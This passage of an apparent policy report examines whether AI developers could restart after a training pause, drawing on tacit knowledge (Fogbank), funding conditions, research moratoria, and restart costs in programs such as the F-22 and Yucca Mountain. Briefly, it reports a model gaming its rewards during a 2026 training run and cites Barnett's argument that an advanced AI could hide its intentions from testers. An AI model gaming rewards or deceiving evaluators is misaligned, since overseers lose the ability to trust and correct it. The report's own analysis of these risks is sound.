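Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, measured forgetting in individuals in a laboratory. He paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away explained 71 percent of the variation in how much they forgot. The psychological research he reviewed suggests that people forget little of a continuous skill such as cycling but a good deal of a procedure such as operating a computer.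 Starting a large training run seems closer to a procedure. A skill learned in a day probably fades faster than one an engineer has used for years, so his numbers are a poor guide to AI staff. But his participants were bad at judging what they still remembered, so a paused developer would be unwise to rely on its engineers' own view of whether they are ready to restart.

### Fogbank

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams hold but have not fully written down, sometimes because they do not realize that it matters. The US nuclear weapons program found this knowledge hard to replace when it tried to remake Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead.

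The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed it again in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, no longer knew how to make it. According to a GAO report quoted by Fox News, this was because the agency "had kept few records of the process" and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

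Engineers searched the old records and had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. In September the agency made Fogbank a major priority, with "Code Blue" status, but that effort also failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The engineers found a workable method about a year later. GAO reported that the agency spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

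The missing piece was apparently an impurity, according to Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which cites an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's own journal, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Written instructions can fail when a process depends on an impurity that nobody thought to specify. Engineers can follow every recorded step with cleaner ingredients and get a worse result, and tests will show that the material is wrong but not why.

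Critics dispute how much of the delay to blame on lost knowledge. GAO found that NNSA had a plan to limit this risk but failed to carry it out effectively. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that the episode shows terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Nukewatch argues that reviving production took only some emphasis on the task, and that advocates of new warhead designs had used the loss of Fogbank to support their case. Lost knowledge and poor management can both explain the delay, since an agency that has lost a process needs good management to recover it. In any case, the loss was reversible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that by early 2009 a government spokesman was saying that all the problems with Fogbank had been resolved.

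By 1995 the weapons laboratories were building an archive of know-how that scientists had passed to one another since the Second World War, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Scientists at Los Alamos feared that without it the country would not be able to restart weapons production in 10 or 20 years. In 2007 NNSA was still struggling to make Fogbank. An archive can hold only what somebody recorded, and the people who could have filled the gaps were gone. The laboratory is still working on the problem. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of training staff as well as its work on preserving records.

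### What an AI developer's records preserve

No published study measures forgetting at an AI developer, so applying any of this to AI is inference. The best reason for optimism is that AI developers keep unusually complete records. Their code, data, settings and saved model states do not degrade with time, and their logs show how each training run behaved from step to step. A developer can therefore repeat much of its earlier work by running the same files, whereas NNSA had few records of how it made Fogbank.

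An AI developer would probably also forget more slowly than Lockheed because it learns in a different way. Benkard distinguishes industries such as aircraft assembly, where workers improve mainly through repetition, from industries such as semiconductors, where engineers keep making small adjustments to the process. Those adjustments stay in place when the engineers leave. Training a model seems closer to making chips, because most improvements end up in code or settings.

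Judgment is harder to store. A log may show that engineers lowered the learning rate, but not why they did it or what else they considered. Before a large run, staff have to guess which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. During the run, they have to decide whether to wait out a sudden jump in errors or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic threw away three days of training in February 2026 and returned to a checkpoint, but its engineers first had to recognize that the model was gaming its rewards.

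Lockheed's forgetting wasted labor, but a lapse in judgment at an AI developer would mostly waste compute. Losing three days on 100,000 chips with a four-year life costs about $7 million in depreciation alone. So a team that is only slightly worse at spotting trouble could be expensive, even if it writes code as fast as before.

Old records also become less useful when the equipment changes. A developer that resumes after a long pause will probably use newer chips, and its old code may not work with the software that runs on them. Suppose the change is about as large as the one between the two versions of the L-1011. After a year's pause, the developer would retain 61 percent of its experience, and only 70 percent of that would apply to the new system, leaving 43 percent. With Lockheed's learning curve, the work would take about 1.7 times as much labor as before.

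But in a field that changes quickly, much of what staff know would soon be out of date. David and Brachet, writing about technological change in general, argue that a firm loses less when experienced people leave if new methods have made their experience less valuable. If a developer pauses alone for two years, some of the techniques it forgets will be ones its rivals have abandoned, though it will have to learn the new ones. In a general pause, methods would change more slowly, so the old know-how would stay useful for longer and forgetting it would be a greater loss.

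AI systems that write most of a company's code could preserve its know-how or erode it. They could preserve it because they do not resign or get out of practice. A system with access to years of code, logs and internal messages could tell a new engineer why a setting has a certain value, if somebody recorded the reason. Transcripts of the system's own work may also contain explanations that a human programmer would not have written down.

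On the other hand, people learn by doing the work, and engineers who mostly approve code written by AI do less of it. Their company might have lost much of its human know-how before a pause began, so the pause itself would cause less of the loss. The company would also depend on models that the pause may make unavailable, as OpenAI's pause did in September. A company that stops because it cannot trust its best model can hardly rely on that model to explain how the training system works.

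Developers could check for forgetting by using their own records to compare how often runs failed, and how long engineers took to repair them, before and after a pause. Forgetting would probably be hard to detect in the pauses of 2026, because even at Lockheed's rate of forgetting, an 11-day stop adds only about 1 percent to the labor a task needs.

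## Funding and permission that may not return

A developer that keeps its chips, staff and know-how through a pause can still be unable to restart, because other people control the money and legal permission it needs. During the pause, investors and lenders may commit their money elsewhere, and governments may do the same or turn the pause into a ban. The developer can't reverse any of these decisions by itself.

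### How a pause reaches the people who pay

Big investors often pay in stages and attach conditions. Amazon committed $50 billion to the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. A long training pause would delay artificial general intelligence, and safety concerns have already delayed the listing. Sam Altman told Fortune in September that listing at this stage would be "ill-advised" because OpenAI needed more time for safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Unless Amazon has relaxed its terms, OpenAI will probably have to wait for the $35 billion too.

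A deadline makes such a condition much harsher. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, it was to receive $10 billion first and the rest by the end of the year. Investors could cut the total by as much as $10 billion if OpenAI had not become a for-profit company by December 31, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*. OpenAI met that deadline, and a training pause would not have prevented it. But if investors set a similar deadline for a new model, a developer that paused for a few months could lose the money for good.

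Loans can be more dangerous than missed instalments because they often require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, and a borrower that falls below it may have to repay the whole loan at once. For example, a developer that holds $24 billion, must keep $10 billion and loses $2 billion a month has seven months before it breaches the contract. If a pause raises its monthly loss to $3.5 billion, because sales fall while its fixed compute payments continue, it has only four months.

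The developer's suppliers borrow as well. Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, raised $20 billion in November 2026, half by selling shares and half by borrowing. It then said its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. If lenders had refused, OpenAI could have lost future computing capacity even if it had kept all its commitments.

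Customers are the least affected as long as they can keep using existing models. In the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI twice paused some of its training, its revenue rose by about 50 percent to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A longer pause would be a harder test, since rivals' models would improve while OpenAI's stayed the same.

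A joint public project depends on member governments, most of which set their budgets every year. If the project stops, its unspent money is an obvious source of funds for a finance ministry's other priorities. The international project that Forethought outlines would also rely on staged equity sales, and a pause before one of them could leave the next training run without money.

### Why investors react to the news

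The delay itself is a small part of what investors fear. If they want a return of 15 percent a year, a company whose future profits all arrive 11 days late is worth about 0.4 percent less. A six-month delay lowers the company's value by about 7 percent, and a one-year delay lowers it by about 13 percent.

Investors also learn something from the decision to pause. Imagine that they see a 20 percent chance that a developer's models have a serious flaw, which would halve the company's value. They expect a developer with such a flaw to pause 60 percent of the time, and a sound developer 15 percent of the time. After a pause, they put the chance of a serious flaw at

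$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.15}=50\%$$

and the company's expected value falls by 17 percent before anyone counts the delay. The fall is much smaller if sound developers pause often. If a published rule made them stop after every security incident, so that they paused 50 percent of the time, the estimated chance of a serious flaw would rise only to 23 percent and the value would fall by about 2 percent. A pause might even reassure investors who had worried that the company was careless.

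Share prices in September 2026 are consistent with investors treating a pause as a sign of what is to come. On September 28, shares in SK Hynix and Samsung, which make memory chips for AI, fell by 4.6 and 4.8 percent. *Aktien von SK hynix und Samsung unter Druck*, an article on a German financial site, attributes the fall to OpenAI's training pause. The fall was far larger than a short delay at one developer could justify, although nobody knew then how long the pause would last. Investors seem to have worried that the whole industry would buy fewer chips.

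Two weeks earlier, shareholders had reacted to talk of a slowdown alone. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that is one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell by as much as 13 percent on September 14, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) links the fall to calls for slower development, which Amodei had joined two days before. Yet Stanciuc also reports that SoftBank secured a loan of $11.87 billion for OpenAI, above its $10 billion target. Lenders may have reacted differently because they lose money only if the borrower cannot repay, while shareholders lose as soon as expected growth slows. Lenders may also have committed the money before September 14.

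### OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026

OpenAI sought new funding during its second pause. On September 29, two days before it resumed training, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early December it had raised at most half the amount it sought.

| Date in 2026 | Reported state of the fundraising | Valuation |
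| --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 | Previous round closed at $122 billion | $852 billion |
| September 29 | Seeking at least $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion |
| October 23 | Seeking $30 billion at a lower price | $1.25 trillion |
| October 30 | Seeking about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| November 6 | First $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| November 12 | $15 billion raised | $1.25 trillion |
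| Early December | Round of up to $20 billion still open | $1.25 trillion |

The $11 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The $15 billion figure comes from CNBC, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It is unclear whether the higher figure includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had extended the deadline and was still struggling to close the round, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

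None of these reports cites the pause as a cause. Rai lists investors who thought the price was too high, were tired of funding AI companies, or wanted to see how Anthropic priced its own listing first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* mentions investors' unease about the sums going into AI. One backer said the fundraising had begun amid enthusiasm before the market reversed sharply, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*.

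The timing also suggests that the pause was not the main cause. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) notes that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6. OpenAI had resumed training five days earlier. The large falls came afterwards, and Gulf News' *South Korean stocks plunge 8% as global chip selloff deepens* attributes one of the worst days to high US inflation and a slump in the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers. The pause may have made a few investors more cautious, but the market would probably have fallen without it.

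Anthropic's listing is a rough comparison. The company had also paused some training that summer, and its chief executive was publicly asking the industry to slow down. In November it raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below earlier expectations of about $2 trillion, according to Sky News Arabia. A brief pause evidently does not make investors refuse to fund a developer. They also had an ordinary financial reason to prefer Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million in the latest quarter, compared with about $13.5 billion for OpenAI.

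A funding shortfall matters so much to OpenAI because of those losses. Excluding share-based pay, which uses no cash, it lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion a month. At that rate, $15 billion covers about four months of losses and $30 billion about eight. A developer losing money this fast has to return to investors often, and a long pause could force it to do so at a bad time. Investors who have just bought Anthropic's shares also have less to spend on OpenAI's. If a pause makes a developer raise money two months late, investors may have already given the money to its rival, and the developer could not recover it by resuming work.

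### The United States leaves ITER and returns

A joint public program can lose a major government's funding partway through, as the fusion project ITER did. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia spent the 1990s designing an experimental reactor as equal partners. Congress cut off US funding in 1998, and the United States left. The other three carried on with a smaller design.

The partners had already been looking for savings, because none of them was eager to pay for a machine estimated to cost about $10 billion. The American departure made a cheaper one hard to avoid. The new design cost about half as much and had less than half the plasma volume, and its planned fusion power fell from 1,500 to 500 megawatts. The goal changed from ignition, where the plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating, to producing ten times as much fusion power as the heating put in. ITER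 is building the smaller reactor in southern France today, so the change was permanent for the project.

For the United States, leaving the ITER fusion project was much easier to reverse. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the country would rejoin, and it signed the construction agreement in 2006. It took on one-eleventh of the construction cost, the same share as every other member except the European Union, which pays five-elevenths as host. All members have access to the results. But the United States had lost influence. It had no part in completing the new design, and the project's design center in San Diego had closed.

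Signing the ITER agreement did not make the American return secure, either. The agreement came into force in October 2007, and two months later Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested for ITER that year. Congress later restored the funding, but the other members had learned that it could decline to fund the American commitment in any annual budget.

ITER survived the loss of a funder because three others kept paying and no rival was about to build the same reactor first. An AI project led by the United States would have neither protection. If its main funder left for five years, American allies might be unable to pay for frontier training, and an outside company or country could overtake the project.

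### Why a temporary pause might become a ban

Funding can return when markets or governments change. Legal permission may be harder to recover, according to the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite halt, by which he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but worried that it might not stay brief.

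He argued that if developers must prove a system is safe before they may resume, they may never manage it, because an advanced AI could hide its intentions even from close examination. He doubted that anyone could meet this standard in six months, or even in decades. The officials deciding would then extend the pause, since nobody would blame them for waiting.

The people defending the pause would also change. Workers who fear for their jobs, or people who like things as they are, could come to defend a restriction that safety researchers had proposed. A regulator set up to run the pause could add requirements until they amounted to a ban. Barnett compares this with American nuclear power, which remained legal but barely added capacity after 1990.

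He adds that a pause becomes harder to end the longer it lasts. If governments see a compute overhang building, they have a reason to extend the pause, and extending it makes the eventual jump in capabilities larger.

Barnett supports this with examples of moratoria that ended and others that became lasting restrictions, but a few well-known cases are not enough to estimate a probability, so his range of 10 to 50 percent is a judgment. One of his examples also fits badly. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Barnett treats the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere as that pause written into law, but it was a new restriction that governments had to negotiate after the pause had collapsed.

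### Research moratoria that ended

Biologists have stopped and restarted dangerous research several times. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group wanted time to assess the hazards and called for an international meeting, which was held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

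The scientists at Asilomar agreed to use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them, without proof that recombinant DNA was safe. This is a good answer to Barnett's point about proof, because it shows that a pause can end when people accept a set of precautions. The example is less reassuring for AI if he is right that a system might deceive the people testing it, which bacteria do not do.

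In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month pause on the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It later extended the pause, as Barnett's argument would predict. But the council had also appointed a panel of residents, which recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed.

Bird flu researchers also paused their work for longer than they had planned. In January 2012 they announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted about a year, until they judged that governments had had time to review their safety rules.

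In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It set no end date. Funding would depend on a new policy, to be written after a study of the risks and benefits and advice from a federal biosecurity board. During the pause, NIH exempted about half of the roughly 20 affected projects. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

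Laboratories could not resume work as soon as they were allowed to apply for funding. In early 2019, two leading laboratories were only about to resume bird flu experiments they had stopped in 2014. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that again halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

### Restrictions that lasted

Human germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations would inherit. Clinical trials need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress has barred the agency from considering applications for trials that would use germline editing. The ban is part of an annual spending law and would expire each year, but Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the ban out of a draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

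A review of the evidence cannot easily end this ban, because the agency that would carry it out is not allowed to accept applications. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 proposed conditions for going ahead. They wanted good evidence of safety and a "broad societal consensus", but did not say who could declare that such a consensus existed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The public outrage made it even harder for any government to relax its rules.

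Germany's nuclear moratorium is Barnett's best example of a short pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months while experts reviewed safety. The experts reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failures. Parliament nevertheless voted that summer to abandon nuclear power, and the reactors that had closed for the review never restarted. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, but it did not restore their permission to run the reactors.

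The decision also had causes that predated the moratorium. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. Many voters already wanted the reactors closed, and the pause gave politicians an opportunity to close them.

### What separated them

| Restriction | End date at the start | Condition for lifting it | Who could lift it | What happened |
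| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A meeting early in 1975 | Hazards assessed, precautions agreed | The scientists, then NIH through its rules | Most work allowed after seven months |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Three months | Advice from a residents' panel | City council | Ended after seven months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | Time for governments to review their rules | The researchers | Ended after a year |
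| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None | A new review policy | Health department and NIH | Ended after 38 months |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | A safety review | Government and parliament | Oldest reactors never restarted |
| US germline trials, 2015 | One year, renewable | None | Congress | Still in force |

End dates seem to matter least. The Cambridge and bird flu pauses both ran past theirs, Germany's three-month pause became permanent, and Congress can renew a one-year ban indefinitely. The gain-of-function pause ended even though it had no end date. An end date forces someone to review the pause but doesn't determine what they decide.

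A condition for lifting a pause appears more useful if somebody can meet it. NIH could lift the gain-of-function pause because the government had promised to write a policy, which officials could complete. A requirement to prove that a technology is harmless could never be fully met. The people in charge also wanted the work to continue, which helped. NIH exists to fund research, whereas members of Congress gain little by defending embryo editing.

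Six cases are too few to separate these causes. Moral objections may explain the germline ban better than its wording does. Many people oppose inherited changes to the human genome even if doctors could make them safely, so more safety data would not persuade them. A pause meant only to make AI safer would be easier to lift than one that had also come to protect jobs. Commercial pressure could also help end a pause, since AI companies and their investors have far more to gain from a restart than the flu researchers did. But German power companies also had a lot of money at stake, and they lost.

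OpenAI's September pause had both features that helped in biology. The company set a condition it could meet, closing the network gap and finishing testing its systems for other flaws, and it decided for itself when to resume. The same features make it easy to end a pause too early, because a developer that loses money every day it waits is a poor judge of whether its safeguards are good enough.

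Some supporters of a long halt see its persistence as an advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no end date. David Manheim, who debated Barnett that year, wanted lasting restrictions on every kind of system that nobody had rigorously shown to be safe. If advanced AI is as dangerous as they believe, a pause that expired before the safety problem was solved would achieve little.

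That is a coherent reason to want a halt, but it conflicts with the asymmetry argument, under which a small group could order a halt because it is easy to undo. A pause would be hard to undo if new laws and interest groups defended it for decades, and harder still if resuming required a large majority. Anyone who wants a halt because it would last should expect it to need as much support as any other decision with lasting effects.

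## What it costs to restart interrupted programs

An organization that regains funding and permission still has to pay to recover its former ability. No frontier AI program has reopened after a long closure, so the evidence on restart costs comes from other large technical programs: a fighter aircraft, a nuclear waste site, a reactor, the Space Shuttle and a class of submarines. In most of them, people, suppliers and outdated parts added far more to the cost of restarting than stored equipment and records did.

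### The F-22 production line

The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. In April 2009 the defense secretary announced that production would stop at 187 aircraft. Congress wanted to know how the Air Force could keep the option of building more. RAND, a research organization that works for the Air Force, supplied cost estimates in 2011.

Keeping the tools was cheap. The plane needed about 39,700 special tools, and the Air Force would keep 29,900 of them anyway for repairs and spare parts. Packing the other 9,800 into shipping containers and moving them to storage would cost $17 million, and storage and upkeep would add about $150,000 a year. Over ten years, the total would be less than a tenth of the $194 million the tools had originally cost.

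RAND then estimated the cost of building 75 more aircraft with no production gap, with a short gap and with a longer one. All figures are in 2010 dollars.

| | No gap | Gap of 9 to 18 months | Gap of at least two and a half years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and facilities | None | $21 million | $29 million |
| Setting up tools | None | $13 million | $74 million |
| Hiring and training | None | $51 million | $70 million |
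| Requalifying suppliers | None | $42 million | $134 million |
| **Total one-off restart cost** | None | $127 million | $307 million |
| **Cost of building 75 aircraft** | $13.7 billion | $16.7 billion | $17.4 billion |
| **Average per aircraft** | $183 million | $222 million | $233 million |

After the short gap, building the aircraft would cost $3 billion more than with no gap, about 24 times the one-off costs. Most of the increase would come from lost learning, because inexperienced workers take longer and suppliers charge more for parts. The rest would come from building only a few aircraft in the first year or two. RAND budgeted only 20 days of training for each new worker, so most of the cost of inexperience is counted in the cost of building the aircraft.

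These figures can't show how know-how fades as a gap gets longer, because RAND based the learning penalty on the average of earlier aircraft programs that stopped and restarted, and assumed that the length of the gap didn't make much difference. That assumption conflicts with the forgetting curves economists have fitted to aircraft production. RAND also warned that the amount of learning retained could change the total by as much as several billion dollars. Workers were recording shortcuts and filming difficult procedures for future crews, but RAND assumed no savings from this because nobody knew how well it would work.

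Suppliers were another weak point. In an earlier RAND survey, few suppliers expected to go out of business, but nearly 20 percent were at high risk of a problem that would make them unavailable after a two-year gap. One welding plant in Washington State made structural parts for the F-22 and had no other customers. It said it would need $30 million to stay open for 18 months until a restart. If it closed, it would need four to five years to start making qualified parts again.

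For some suppliers, the cheapest option was also the slowest to restart. A research reactor at the University of California, Davis, was the only known facility in the country that could check one large titanium part for hidden flaws. Keeping its specialists for another year would cost about $300,000. Letting them go and training people later would cost about $175,000, but recertifying the staff would take 12 to 18 months. Keeping the specialists might be well worth the extra money for a program that needs to restart quickly.

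### The Air Force's larger estimate

In 2016 a House committee asked the Air Force what it would cost to build 194 more F-22s. The War Zone (2018), a defense news site, later obtained the study, which put the start-up cost at $9.87 billion:

| Start-up cost | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.77 billion | 58% |
| Additional government costs | $1.50 billion | 15% |
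| Requalifying suppliers | $1.22 billion | 12% |
| Other restart costs | $1.16 billion | 12% |
| Refurbishing tools | $0.23 billion | 2% |

This total is 32 times RAND's $307 million, but the two estimates cover different things. The Air Force priced a much larger order in 2016 dollars and included its own extra costs and the redesign of outdated subsystems, whereas RAND priced a restart of the existing version. Adjusting for price increases of about 10 percent between 2010 and 2016 raises RAND's figure to about $340 million. Without the redesigns and extra government costs, the Air Force's figure falls to $2.6 billion, still almost eight times RAND's adjusted figure.

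The longer interruption probably explains part of the remaining difference. RAND's estimate was for a restart before the 2016 fiscal year. By the time of the Air Force study, the last F-22 was more than four years old, and the plane's former production sites either no longer existed or were in use for other aircraft, such as the F-35.

The Air Force also had little interest in a low estimate. As recently as February 2016, it had denied wanting to restart production (Fortune, 2016), and it worried that new F-22s would take money from the F-35. The War Zone suspected that officials had settled on the conclusion before the study began. The study cost about $37,000 and relied heavily on RAND's work. One of the four subsystems was an unspecified placeholder, in case something else needed replacing. The Air Force did not consider whether F-35 parts or suppliers could reduce the cost.

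Still, some redesign was needed because the radar and engine were both out of production. Even if the Air Force's estimate was twice the true cost of the redesigns, they would cost more than 12 times as much as refurbishing the tools. Storing the tools had kept about 95 percent of them available, but it could not preserve the rest of the supply chain.

Some of the redesign cost would probably have arisen without a gap. If the Air Force had kept buying F-22s, it would eventually have wanted newer electronics, and the redesigned planes would have been better than the old ones. The full $5.77 billion is therefore too high an estimate of the interruption's cost.

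The War Zone's *Study On Restarting F-22 Production Has Finally Arrived, Here’s The Verdict* compares the Air Force's estimate of $206 million to $216 million per plane with the $137 million cost of the last F-22. Most of the difference probably comes from inflation and from what each figure includes, rather than from the gap in production, because RAND expected an average of $183 million even with no gap.

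The Air Force never restarted production, so nobody has tested either estimate against actual costs. In 2017 a spokeswoman said restarting "wouldn't make economic or operational sense," according to the military news site SOFREP.

### Yucca Mountain

The work that stopped at Yucca Mountain was mostly scientific and legal, whereas the F-22 was a manufacturing program. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had spent three decades and billions of dollars studying the Nevada site as a permanent store for nuclear waste. In 2008 it applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build. NRC staff would review the safety case, and then judges would hear roughly 300 challenges from Nevada and other parties. DOE planned to defend its application with dozens of expert witnesses.

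In March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application and began closing the program. It told about 180 federal employees that their jobs would end on September 30. GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011) calls the efforts to keep them "minimal," and people left as soon as they found other work. Another 60 scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories moved to other projects.

The closure was also hasty. DOE's main contractor said a shutdown of this size normally takes two years or more, but agreed to finish in less than four months. It did so partly by saving unfinished technical work as it stood, without notes on its purpose or what remained to be done. DOE never approved a formal shutdown plan. An NRC licensing board rejected the withdrawal in June 2010, but the dismantling continued.

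DOE took much more care with its records, preserving 3.6 million documents related to the application, along with scientific databases and about 60 million emails and attachments. The administrator of the system for searching the licensing documents warned that reviving it would be very difficult after five years and unlikely to succeed after ten, because software and hardware would change and the staff who knew the system would be gone. NRC shut the system down in 2011, but later moved the documents into its general records system and opened them to the public in August 2016. GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2017) reports problems with only about 160 of the millions of documents.

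NRC did restart half of the process. In October 2010, its staff were preparing to release a key volume of the safety review the next month when the chairman told them to stop. They wrote technical reports to preserve what they had learned. After a court ordered NRC to continue, work resumed in January 2014 and the volume came out that October. Finishing a volume that had been about a month from release took around nine months, although the staff were also completing three others. All four were out by the end of January 2015.

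The hearings never resumed. GAO identified four steps that would be needed:

1. NRC's commissioners would have to order a restart, set a timetable and find the money.
2. NRC, DOE and the other parties would have to rebuild their teams and facilities, and update old documents.
3. The parties would have to question witnesses and complete the hearings.
4. The commissioners would have to make the final decision on construction.

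In 2014, NRC estimated that it would spend $330 million to resume and complete the Yucca Mountain hearings, which could take up to five years. People sometimes quote this figure as the cost of restarting Yucca Mountain, but it excludes DOE's costs. DOE made no estimate of those, but they would probably be large because it would have to answer every challenge. Most of the $330 million might also have been necessary without an interruption, since the hearings had barely begun. Spread over five years, it comes to $66 million a year, within the $29 million to $70 million a year that NRC received for Yucca Mountain between 2005 and 2010.

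Eight of DOE's former expert witnesses estimated how long they would need to prepare to testify again, and their answers ranged from a few weeks to eight months. Six of the eight said a new expert with similar qualifications would need at least a year. DOE officials thought newcomers were unlikely to need several years, because the application was designed to be easy to trace and support staff could help. GAO concluded that, even with millions of documents available, a new witness would generally need about twice as long as a former one.

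By 2017 about a third of the few hundred people who had worked on the project at Sandia had retired. The rest were still at the laboratory but had other work, so their managers would have had to release them for a restart. Reassigning staff instead of dismissing them keeps them within reach, but it helps only if their new managers agree to let them go.

The main obstacle was a lack of lasting political support. The records and many of the experts were still there, and DOE had not cited any technical or safety problem when it withdrew. In March 2017 a new administration announced that it would request $120 million to restart licensing and begin a temporary storage program, but Congress did not fund the restart.

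### Watts Bar 2

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, stopped building the second reactor at Watts Bar, Tennessee, in 1985, resumed work 22 years later, and finished it. TVA had cancelled reactors at three other sites, but it only deferred this one, which it described in its *Watts Bar 2 White Paper* as "a valuable option", and it kept the construction permit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the permit's completion date in 2008, less than a year after TVA gave notice that it would resume, according to the commission's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Reactivation*.

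TVA (2007) expected to finish the Watts Bar Unit 2 reactor in five years for $2.49 billion. By April 2012, TVA had said it needed another $1.5 billion to $2 billion and about three more years, according to *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Project Set-Up and Management Issues*, an audit by its inspector general. Completing the reactor cost $4.7 billion, according to the engineering magazine ENR, and it entered service in October 2016.

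TVA blamed its own planning. A senior manager told ENR that TVA had based the estimate on its work at Browns Ferry in Alabama without accounting for how Watts Bar differed, and had started construction too early. According to Power Magazine, staff had also not completed the "walk downs," detailed inspections of the existing plant that should have supported the first estimate. After a 22-year break, TVA could not rely on old records to judge how much work was left, particularly since it had taken parts from the idle reactor.

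Changes in the work, particularly safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident and new cybersecurity rules, also added a relatively small amount to the bill, about $125 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 final completion cost approved*.

The cost of the interruption itself is hard to determine because estimates of how complete the reactor was in 1985 differ. TVA put it at 80 percent, after spending about $1.7 billion. At that rate, the remaining 20 percent would have cost about $0.4 billion, or $1.3 billion after adjusting for prices, which have roughly tripled since around 1980. By this calculation, TVA paid more than three times as much because it waited. But World Nuclear News says the reactor was only about 55 percent complete. The remaining 45 percent would then have cost about $4.2 billion in later prices, close to what TVA actually paid.

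The 80 percent figure seems too high, because the reactor was only 70 percent finished in April 2012, more than four years after work resumed. TVA may have counted work in 1985 that it later had to redo, or removed more equipment than it accounted for in its original figure. Either way, an organization that measures progress by what it had completed before a long pause may greatly underestimate the work remaining.

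### The Space Shuttle after Challenger

The Space Shuttle program kept most of its workforce through a 32-month interruption. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the other three shuttles and did not fly again until September 29, 1988. Contractors laid off some workers at the launch site in Florida, but most of the engineers and technicians stayed. They had plenty of work, because NASA had to redesign the booster joint that caused the accident, test it at full scale and review the rest of the vehicle.

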